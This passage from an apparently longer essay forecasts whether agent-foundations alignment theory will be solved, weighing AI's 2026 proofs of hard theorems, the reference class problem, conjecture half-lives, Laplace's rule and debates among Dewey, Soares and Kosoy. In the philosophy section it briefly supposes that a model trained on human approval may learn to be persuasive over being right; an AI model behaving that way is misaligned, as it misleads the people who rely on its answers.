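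The problems solved in autumn were harder. In October an OpenAI model proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which puts a looser limit on the error in counting primes than the Riemann hypothesis does. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that the proof needed only hidden connections between old concepts, although mathematicians had long expected it to need new ones. Alexander Dunn, who helped develop some of the techniques the proof relies on, called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas".

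Nobody can yet say the same with confidence about the full Riemann hypothesis. In March Tao said that a proof would need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. Zador writes in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* that the proof needed no new kind of mathematics, as far as mathematicians can tell. He sorted its steps using a list of 35 fields and found steps in 12 of them. In 29 per cent of cases where one step uses another, the two come from different fields. Both figures are higher than for the four other proofs he examined. But he is not a mathematician, and he did the sorting automatically, from file names and the names of results. The Lean and Mathlib communities look forward to explanations of the proof's "new ideas". According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, experts can't make sense of the outline that Alpöge published with the proof.

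It is also unclear how much of the thinking was Alpöge's. Quanta Magazine writes that this result, unlike other recent ones, seems to have required the expertise of the person guiding the AI. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) summarises his own account, in which he led the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion near the end. In September Epoch AI introduced the label "human + AI" for problems that people would probably not have solved without AI but AI did not solve alone.

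Combining old ideas can still produce a new definition. Kolmogorov based his axioms for probability on measure theory, which Émile Borel and Henri Lebesgue had developed to deal with lengths and areas. His achievement was to see that it also fitted chance. If the right definition of an agent is already in some distant branch of mathematics, an AI system that has learned from the literature of every branch may be well placed to find it. But the system would also have to recognise that the definition fits, and a proof checker can't verify that.

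### What a proof checker leaves to people

Mathematicians disagree about how much of their work consists of proving things. In *Evaluating mathematical merit*, Guo (2026) proposes crediting people only for what standard AI tools can't reproduce, such as choosing the problem, creating concepts and organising a theory. Willison (2026) quotes a description of Tao's hopes for "big mathematics", in which people do the creative parts and AI does most of the technical work. Claude's suggestion to Alpöge is a reason to doubt that this division will stay so clear.

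In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis (2026) describes one of his best theorems, which takes only a few pages to prove once the preliminaries are right. The preliminaries are even easier. But the creative process drained him so much that he never submitted the paper to a journal. An AI system that starts from his finished definitions would have little left to do.

Because people already agreed on what the Riemann hypothesis says, they could trust 17 million lines that none of them had read. Mathlib has no agreed statement of what it means for an AI system to be aligned. If researchers wrote one and an AI system proved that some design satisfied it, a computer could check every step of the proof, but the design could still be dangerous if the statement left something out. This is Muehlhauser's old warning about turning philosophy into mathematics, and it becomes more pressing as AI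 produces proofs faster.

A statement can also be correct and have no practical use. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that even OpenAI's best version of the new algorithm is no faster than trying every setting of the switches for puzzles with fewer than 2^131071 switches and rules. The observable universe has only about 2^266 atoms. The refutation still answers Impagliazzo and Paturi's question, which was about what happens as puzzles grow without limit. Much of agent foundations also consists of theorems about the long run, including those on logical induction. AI could prove many more of these without anyone learning how a system of realistic size will behave.

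An unreadable proof of the right statement would still be valuable. If people understood the exact statement that Soares and Fallenstein wanted, they might be able to rely on a computer-checked proof for much of the explanation of why a system satisfies it. They could not get the statement itself this way, because they would have to understand it to judge whether it left anything out. Bessis quotes the mathematician William Thurston as saying that mathematics produces "clarity and understanding", not theorems by themselves.

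Faster proofs should also help people find definitions, because researchers often discover that a definition is wrong by working out its consequences. Ackermann's fast-growing function, for example, ruled out an early definition of calculation. If an AI system can find such examples overnight, researchers will waste less time on bad definitions.

The benefit depends heavily on whether AI also helps people find definitions. Suppose a theory would take people 40 years, with 30 spent looking for definitions and 10 proving theorems. An AI system that only made the proofs a hundred times faster would reduce the total to just over 30 years. If it also helped people find the definitions three times as fast, the total would be about 10 years.

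### AI in agent foundations itself

In 2026, John Wentworth described how he and his colleague David Lorell used language models in their research. Lorell tried to give a model some of the work about once a day. Wentworth said the models were most useful as a better search engine, for finding known facts that bear on a problem. They also wrote useful code by combining known pieces, and Anthropic's coding tool had recently made coding much faster. Occasionally they completed a proof that was conceptually simple but technically dense. For anything novel, he found them "almost always useless" because they strung together relevant-sounding words that made no sense.

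Lorell said that the newer models Fable and Sol were better at what earlier models already did fairly well, but that it was too early to judge the rest. The autumn results came from still newer models, or from more intensive use of AI than a daily attempt, so Wentworth's experience is only weak evidence about what AI can do for the field now. But it fits the pattern in mathematics up to July, when AI was good at combining known results but had not yet invented a theory.

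Researchers could give some of the field's questions to an AI system today. For example, Kosoy has not fully formalised her claim that her framework avoids contradictory beliefs in cases like Wigner's friend. Once someone states the claim precisely, proving or refuting it is the sort of task AI has become good at. The same applies to many questions about programs that reason about their successors.

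Even a large gain in speed might not answer MIRI's objection that time is short, because the systems that could speed up the theory are also a sign that dangerous AI is closer. Williams reports that Yudkowsky called the Riemann hypothesis "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". If Yudkowsky is right, the number of years matters less than whether AI can help with the theory before it becomes dangerous.

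### Can AI make progress in philosophy?

Wei Dai has long worried that AI will become competent at philosophy later than at science and technology. People would face powerful inventions, and the philosophical questions they raise, before they had reliable help with those questions. AI's progress in mathematics makes this more plausible in one respect. A computer can mark millions of attempted proofs, so developers can train a model on the results. In philosophy, people have to do the marking, and they disagree. A model trained on their approval may learn to be persuasive instead of right.

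Others expect the same abilities to serve both mathematics and philosophy. Mathematicians and philosophers both look for hidden assumptions, draw out consequences and invent counterexamples. After OpenAI's August results, some observers argued that anyone who still expected AI to fail at other intellectual work needed a strong reason. Timothy Williamson's view that philosophy is a science like the others would also support expecting AI's abilities to carry over. Williams leaves open whether they will, and imagines models that solve the hardest mathematical problems but "struggle to plan a wedding".

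The optimists are probably right about counterexamples. Philosophers who agree on little else accept the stopped-clock counterexample. An AI system that produced counterexamples to proposed definitions of agency or value would be useful even if it offered no theory, because people could judge each case for themselves.

Judging a positive answer is much harder. Suppose an AI system proposes 1,000 definitions of an aligned agent, and exactly one is right. A panel of experts always recognises the right one and rejects 95 per cent of the wrong ones. The panel will approve the right definition and about 50 wrong ones, so each approved definition has only about a 2 per cent chance of being right. That chance falls further if the system proposes more wrong definitions for each right one. This hardly matters with proofs, because a good checker accepts almost no wrong ones.

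How much AI helps therefore depends on which parts of agent foundations are mathematical. Those parts may take much less time than past timescales suggest. In the philosophical parts, AI may soon produce more answers than people can judge, and philosophers have not found a reliable way to judge the answers they already have. Dai hopes that we can come to understand philosophical reasoning as well as mathematical reasoning. That would remove the bottleneck, but someone would first have to judge whether a proposed account of philosophical reasoning was correct.

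## How should a comparison be chosen, and how much does it change the forecast?

People who agree about the history of mathematics and of philosophy can still give very different forecasts for agent foundations if they disagree about which history applies. Philosophers of probability call this the reference class problem. The nineteenth-century logician John Venn observed that any person or event has endlessly many properties and so belongs to endlessly many classes. He imagined that living in Madeira harms nine out of ten Englishmen but helps nine out of ten people with tuberculosis. These figures would support opposite advice for an Englishman with tuberculosis.

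The twentieth-century philosopher Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class that has reliable statistics. By that rule, the doctor should look for Englishmen with tuberculosis who moved to Madeira, provided there are enough of them. Each added detail makes the cases more alike but leaves fewer to count. The narrowest class for agent foundations is attempts to define agency mathematically, but there are only a few and none is finished. A forecaster who wants reliable statistics has to turn to the conjectures listed on Wikipedia, which resemble only part of the field.

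Alan Hájek argued in *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007) that this problem affects all the main accounts of probability, though many philosophers had thought it affected only those that define probability as a frequency. If a probability is a degree of belief, for example, you still have to decide which of the things you know should determine it. You can avoid the problem by allowing any beliefs that are consistent with each other, but then the theory gives you no guidance. Hájek's own view is that every probability is relative to some condition, so the Englishman has no single true chance of recovering in Madeira. He conceded that this doesn't settle which condition the doctor should use.

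Insurers make many predictions, so an insurer that groups its customers badly will find out from the claims. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* (2025) argues that statistical methods can keep the reference class problem small across a large number of predictions, though they can't solve it for any one of them. Agent foundations is a single case, so nobody can test a choice of class this way.

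### When does the outside view work?

In 2005, Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued on a mailing list about how to choose a reference class for predicting when AI would arrive. Yudkowsky thought no past cases were similar enough for an outside view. Hanson proposed a class anyway, consisting of past predictions of events that the predictor said were unlike anything else. One could count how often those events happened and how long they took. Yudkowsky objected that anyone who already has an answer in mind will pick a class that supports it, and asked why one shouldn't use predictions by people whose names end in N. He thought the outside view worked only where the class was obvious in advance, as when you can look up the last dozen attempts at much the same thing.

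Hanson (2005), in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, argued that people forecast so badly from details that even a crude outside view is usually a big improvement. He has good evidence for this in everyday tasks. In one experiment, students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before it, as they said they had with similar work in the past.

Yudkowsky described this experiment in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* (2010) and accepted the result, explaining that each essay was like another ball drawn from the same barrel. But nobody has shown that advanced AI comes from the same barrel as the invention of farming, which Hanson compared it to, or the origin of life. In such disputes, each side picks the class it likes and accuses the other of ignoring the outside view, which Yudkowsky called "reference class tennis". The same can happen with agent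 foundations, where a critic can respond to Altair's mention of Turing by mentioning von Bertalanffy.

Yudkowsky's dialogue *The Outside View's Domain* (2008) had suggested a way to recognise such cases. In it, Plato argues that waking follows sleep, so life must follow death. His opponent asks why life isn't more like a candle, which burns down and doesn't light itself again. The opponent argues that when several classes seem equally natural, none of them may give a good estimate, and it is better to think about how the thing works inside. But he admits that engineers can do this reliably only because they understand their parts very precisely. Nobody understands agents that well, so the inside view of agent foundations is weak too.

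Commenting on Yudkowsky's 2010 essay, Hanson said that inside and outside views lie on a continuum, and that people should ask how reliable their categories have been. This helps explain why conjectures are easier to use than unfinished theories. Everyone can agree on whether something is an open conjecture, but nobody can tell in advance whether anyone will eventually define a muddled notion, as happened with computability.

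Daniel Kokotajlo's *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021), published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, recommends that people stop using the term. Kokotajlo had heard it used for at least eight things, including extending a trend, deferring to experts and distrusting anything that sounds like science fiction. People had described the same model of AI's arrival as both an outside view and an inside view. He worried that the label led people to trust hunches in a way that only reference classes justified, and he wanted people to name the method they were using. He would call a comparison an analogy if it involves a few cases that are only loosely similar. By that standard, the comparisons with computability, relativity and Newcomb's problem are all analogies. The lists of conjectures come closest to a proper reference class.

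### The chance of a solution within ten years

Bergal reported a half-life of 117 years for conjectures, which implies about a 6 per cent chance that someone will solve a given conjecture within ten years (1 − 2^(−10/117)).

Another method uses only the age of the problem. If we assume that we are looking at the problem at a random moment in its life, and it has been open for *T* years, the chance of a solution in the next *t* years is *t*/(*T* + *t*). For example, if a problem has been open for 30 years, someone will solve it within ten more only if its whole life is less than 40 years, which puts us in the last quarter of that life. The chance of that is one in four, or 10/(30 + 10).

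| Problem | Open since | Years open in 2026 | Chance of a solution within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's agenda | 2014 | 12 | 45% |
| Repairing AIXI | 2000 | 26 | 28% |
| Newcomb's problem | 1969 | 57 | 15% |
| Interpreting quantum mechanics | 1927 | 99 | 9% |
| Decision theory | 1654 | 372 | 3% |
| A question from ancient Greece | about 375 BC | 2,400 | 0.4% |

The highest forecast is more than a hundred times the lowest, but much of the difference comes from the starting date rather than the field. Dating agent foundations from Pascal in 1654 instead of MIRI's agenda in 2014 divides the forecast by 17. Changing the comparison from the interpretation of quantum mechanics to a question of Plato's divides it by 22. Picking a different starting year can therefore undo the effect of choosing between physics and philosophy.

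The age method is closely related to Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule for repeated trials. Yudkowsky and Cotton-Barratt explain in *Laplace's Rule of Succession* that the rule applies to something like a coin that may be biased, when every degree of bias is equally likely beforehand. After *M* heads and *N* tails, the chance of heads on the next toss is (*M* + 1)/(*M* + *N* + 2). If each year without a solution counts as a tail, MIRI's agenda has had 12 tails, and the chance of a solution next year is 1/14, or 7 per cent. The chance of a solution within ten years is 43 per cent. Counting months instead gives 45 per cent, and as the periods get shorter the answer approaches *t*/(*T* + *t*), where *T* is the agenda's age and *t* is the length of the forecast.

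The choice of period matters much more for a new problem. Before the first toss, Laplace's rule gives a chance of one half, whether a toss stands for a year or a month. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, proposed a correction for using the rule with time. But no such correction can measure how hard a problem is. For a question posed yesterday, *t*/(*T* + *t*) gives a chance of more than 99.9 per cent of an answer within ten years. The method also assumes that every problem has a solution. So the 45 per cent mostly reflects how young MIRI's agenda is, and leaves out what a forecaster could learn from reading the list of open problems.

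The half-life method gives a conjecture the same chance of being solved every year, whereas the age method gives it a smaller chance the longer it stays open. The two agree only for a conjecture that has been open for about 164 years. Sempere (2023) collected 206 conjectures and the years they were posed, to check after a few years whether Laplace's rule had given about the right probabilities. AI may spoil this test, since both methods assume that people will go on solving problems as they did before. Noga Alon, a mathematician who has solved dozens of Erdős's problems, told Quanta Magazine (2026) that AI models are "changing dramatically the way mathematical research is being done".

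### What does ten years of failure show?

When MIRI gave up its Agent Foundations team, the problems on its agenda had been open for ten years. If they were like famous conjectures, we should have expected them to still be open, because a solvable problem with a half-life of 117 years has a 94 per cent chance of remaining open after ten years.

The failure would be stronger evidence that no solution exists if solvable problems of this kind were usually solved quickly. With an invented half-life of eight years, 42 per cent of solvable problems would still be open after ten years. We can calculate how this changes the chance that no solution exists by using 100 imaginary research programmes, 20 of which are looking for something impossible.

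| After ten years | 117-year half-life | 8-year half-life |
|---|---|---|
| Solvable but still open | 75 | 34 |
| Impossible | 20 | 20 |
| Share of open programmes that are impossible | 21% | 37% |

With the longer half-life, ten years of failure raises the chance that a solution is impossible only from 20 to 21 per cent. Even with the shorter half-life, most of the programmes still open have a solution.

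Failure to find a solution is better evidence about speed. Suppose that in 2014 a forecaster thought the two half-lives equally likely. They would have put the chance of a solution within ten years at 32 per cent. After ten years without one, the probability of the longer half-life rises to 94/(94 + 42), or 69 per cent, and the chance of a solution in the next ten years falls to 22 per cent. A forecaster who had always expected the work to take a century would barely change their forecast.

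This calculation treats everything short of a full solution as failure, so it ignores results such as logical induction. It also ignores what MIRI's leaders learned from watching the work. They may have seen promising ideas fail for reasons that made the next ideas look worse. Their loss of hope is therefore better evidence than the ten years alone, though members of the team carried on.

### Researchers instead of years

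Ten years of work by a handful of people is much less effort than ten years by a whole profession, and a problem can stay open for decades simply because nobody has spent a full year on it. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* collection of open problems shows how one might measure effort. The mathematicians who contribute a problem estimate how many people have seriously tried to solve it, and their answers range from 2–4 to 50–100. They also guess how long the best-placed mathematician would need, working full time, to have an even chance of solving it, with answers from about a week to ten years.

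I'll use invented numbers to illustrate how this affects the evidence from MIRI's failure. Suppose an average of two mathematicians work full time on a famous conjecture. Its half-life of 117 years is then 234 researcher-years. Ten people who spend ten years on agent foundations put in 100 researcher-years, and a solvable problem of the same difficulty would remain unsolved after that much work 74 per cent of the time, instead of 94. But if an average of 20 mathematicians work on the conjecture, the figure is 97 per cent. Nobody has counted the people who worked on the conjectures in AI Impacts' list, so we don't know which assumption is closer to the truth.

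Adding up researcher-years also assumes that researchers can share the work. Nate Soares has argued that alignment researchers don't "stack", meaning that a team four times as large wouldn't finish in about a quarter of the time. In his experience, each talented newcomer with a vision of the solution goes off in a new direction. He thought colleagues might make one such person twice as fast, but he had tried several ways to get leading researchers to pursue the same direction, and none worked. He thought fields often begin this way. In his simplest model, every approach takes exactly 30 years to succeed, so pursuing a hundred approaches would still take 30 years from when the first researcher began.

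Soares acknowledged that real approaches would take different lengths of time, so more people would help a little. How much they help depends on how widely those lengths vary. If each approach takes between 20 and 40 years, with every length equally likely, one approach takes 30 years on average, the fastest of four takes 24, and the fastest of nine takes 22. Four researchers who divided the work perfectly would need 7.5 years. But if the approaches were like conjectures, with the same chance of success every year, four independent approaches would succeed as quickly as four people sharing the work. Soares's conclusion therefore requires both that researchers pursue separate approaches and that each approach need many years that nobody can skip.

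In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Vanessa Kosoy replied that Soares's claim is not at all true of her own programme, which has various "shovel-ready" problems that people can work on in parallel. She thought progress had been pretty good for the hours spent, and that nothing had cast doubt on the whole project, though most of the work was still to come. She and Soares may both be right. Once someone has chosen the basic definitions, other people can prove theorems about them, as mathematicians did after Kolmogorov. Soares was describing the people who choose the definitions, and one of them doesn't finish sooner because someone else is working on a different set.

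This dispute affects both how to interpret the field's record and how much to expect from hiring. If progress depends mainly on elapsed time, the field has had only ten or twelve years of a process that may take thirty, so its failure so far means little, but hiring more people won't help much either. If adding researchers does speed up progress, more hiring could make a large difference, and the work already done without success counts for more.

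AI makes effort harder to count, because one person with AI can now do much more in a year than one person could in 2014. *You Are Moving Out Of Your Reference Class* (2025), an essay partly about career planning, argues that historical base rates for what one person can achieve no longer apply. The argument is more convincing for proofs than for definitions.

### Would a finished theory help?

The forecasts so far are about whether researchers will find a theory. In 2017 Daniel Dewey, who led work on technical AI safety at the Open Philanthropy Project, a large funder, estimated how likely a mature theory was to be useful. He was considering the part of MIRI's agenda that dealt with reasoning and decisions. He agreed with MIRI that existing theories such as AIXI were unsatisfactory, but gave only about a 20 per cent chance that a mature theory would significantly help people build aligned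 AI, even if they did little other alignment research. He lowered this to about 10 per cent after allowing for other research, where he had particular hopes for training AI systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of.

Dewey looked for cases in which a complete set of axioms had helped someone design or fix an AI system, and found none. He also thought that a promising theory would have won over more AI researchers. He was cautious about this second reason because few professional philosophers had adopted MIRI's decision theory, which he considered a very significant step forward in philosophy. He respected MIRI's researchers too much to put the chance that they were right as low as 1 per cent. He still wanted someone to fund the work, partly because few people would.

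Much of his hope for the theory depended on advanced AI turning out quite different from the machine learning of 2017. The strongest systems of 2026 are still neural networks, so by his own reasoning the figure would probably be lower today.

Dewey's 10 per cent is conditional on researchers developing a mature theory, so one has to multiply it by the chance that they do. The age method gives a 45 per cent chance of a theory within ten years, which makes the chance of one that arrives in that time and significantly helps 4.5 per cent. With the 6 per cent from conjectures, it is 0.6 per cent. People who argue about whether agency is more like computability or ethics are arguing only about the chance that a theory arrives.

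Dewey took the inside view but also relied on past cases. His search for useful axioms was a small reference class with no successes in it. Soares replied by citing the basic theories of Shannon, Turing and Bayes. He argued that the usefulness of Bayes's and Pearl's work in AI suggests that AI is the sort of subject where basic theory helps. So a forecaster who turns to the details can still end up playing reference class tennis.

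### Mixing classes or splitting the problem

One compromise is to use several classes and give each a weight. Suppose you give 50 per cent of the weight to conjectures (which imply a 6 per cent chance of a solution within ten years), 30 per cent to the age of MIRI's agenda (45 per cent) and 20 per cent to the ancient question (0.4 per cent). The combined forecast is 17 per cent, and nearly 14 of those 17 points come from the age of MIRI's agenda. If you cut its weight to 10 per cent and give the difference to the ancient question, the forecast falls to 8 per cent.

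Kokotajlo objected to this kind of average because people choose the weights by intuition. The example supports him, since it replaces an argument about classes with an argument about weights. But a mixture also shows which disagreements matter. A small change in the weight of the most hopeful class changes the average much more than whether a pessimist compares agent foundations with conjectures or with Plato's questions. The weights should also change over time, because each year without a solution is the strongest evidence against the classes that implied a quick one.

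Alternatively, we can split the agenda and compare each problem with whatever it most resembles. This follows Reichenbach's advice more closely, because part of the agenda may belong to a class with decent statistics even if the whole does not. Here is one way to do this for the four main problems.

| Problem | Comparison | Chance of a solution within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Trusting smarter successors | A famous conjecture | 6% |
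| Logical uncertainty | A problem open since 2014 | 45% |
| Decision theory | Newcomb's problem | 15% |
| Specifying values | An ancient question | 0.4% |

If all four problems are necessary and independent, multiplying the chances gives about 1 in 60,000. That is too pessimistic, because the problems are connected, as Demski and Garrabrant stress, and one insight might solve several. But however closely they are connected, the chance of solving all four can't be higher than the chance of solving the hardest, which is 0.4 per cent here.

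The forecast now depends mainly on whether a safe system requires solving the hardest problem. If Rohin Shah is right that people can postpone most questions about values by building a system that accepts correction, the limit rises to 6 per cent. If AI also quickly solves the mathematics of successors, the limit becomes the 15 per cent for decision theory. The chance of success might be higher still if a designer only has to choose a decision rule, without proving that it is the rational one. People can argue about each of these steps by looking at how a proposed system would work, which they can't do with the question of whether agency is "like" physics.

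Splitting a problem into parts can also distort the forecast. Someone who divides a project into ten steps and gives each an 80 per cent chance of success gets only 11 per cent for the whole by multiplying, which is too low if several of the steps would succeed or fail together. A smaller problem also isn't always more mathematical. Kosoy's agenda includes the question of what it means for an agent to learn well. The usual standard is that after enough experience the agent does nearly as well as if it had known the truth from the start. In her example, one action leads to a permanent reward and another to a permanent loss, and the agent has no way to tell which is which. No agent can be sure of choosing correctly, so none can meet the usual standard.

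Kosoy also describes a terminal that gives a reward only when the agent types a secret string of *n* binary digits. Even the cleverest agent needs about half of 2ⁿ attempts on average, which is more than 500,000 for 20 digits, although the rules are short and every mistake is reversible. Anyone can check these arguments in a few minutes. They leave open which standard of learning should replace the usual one. That problem is a missing definition, and nobody has estimated a half-life for problems of that kind.
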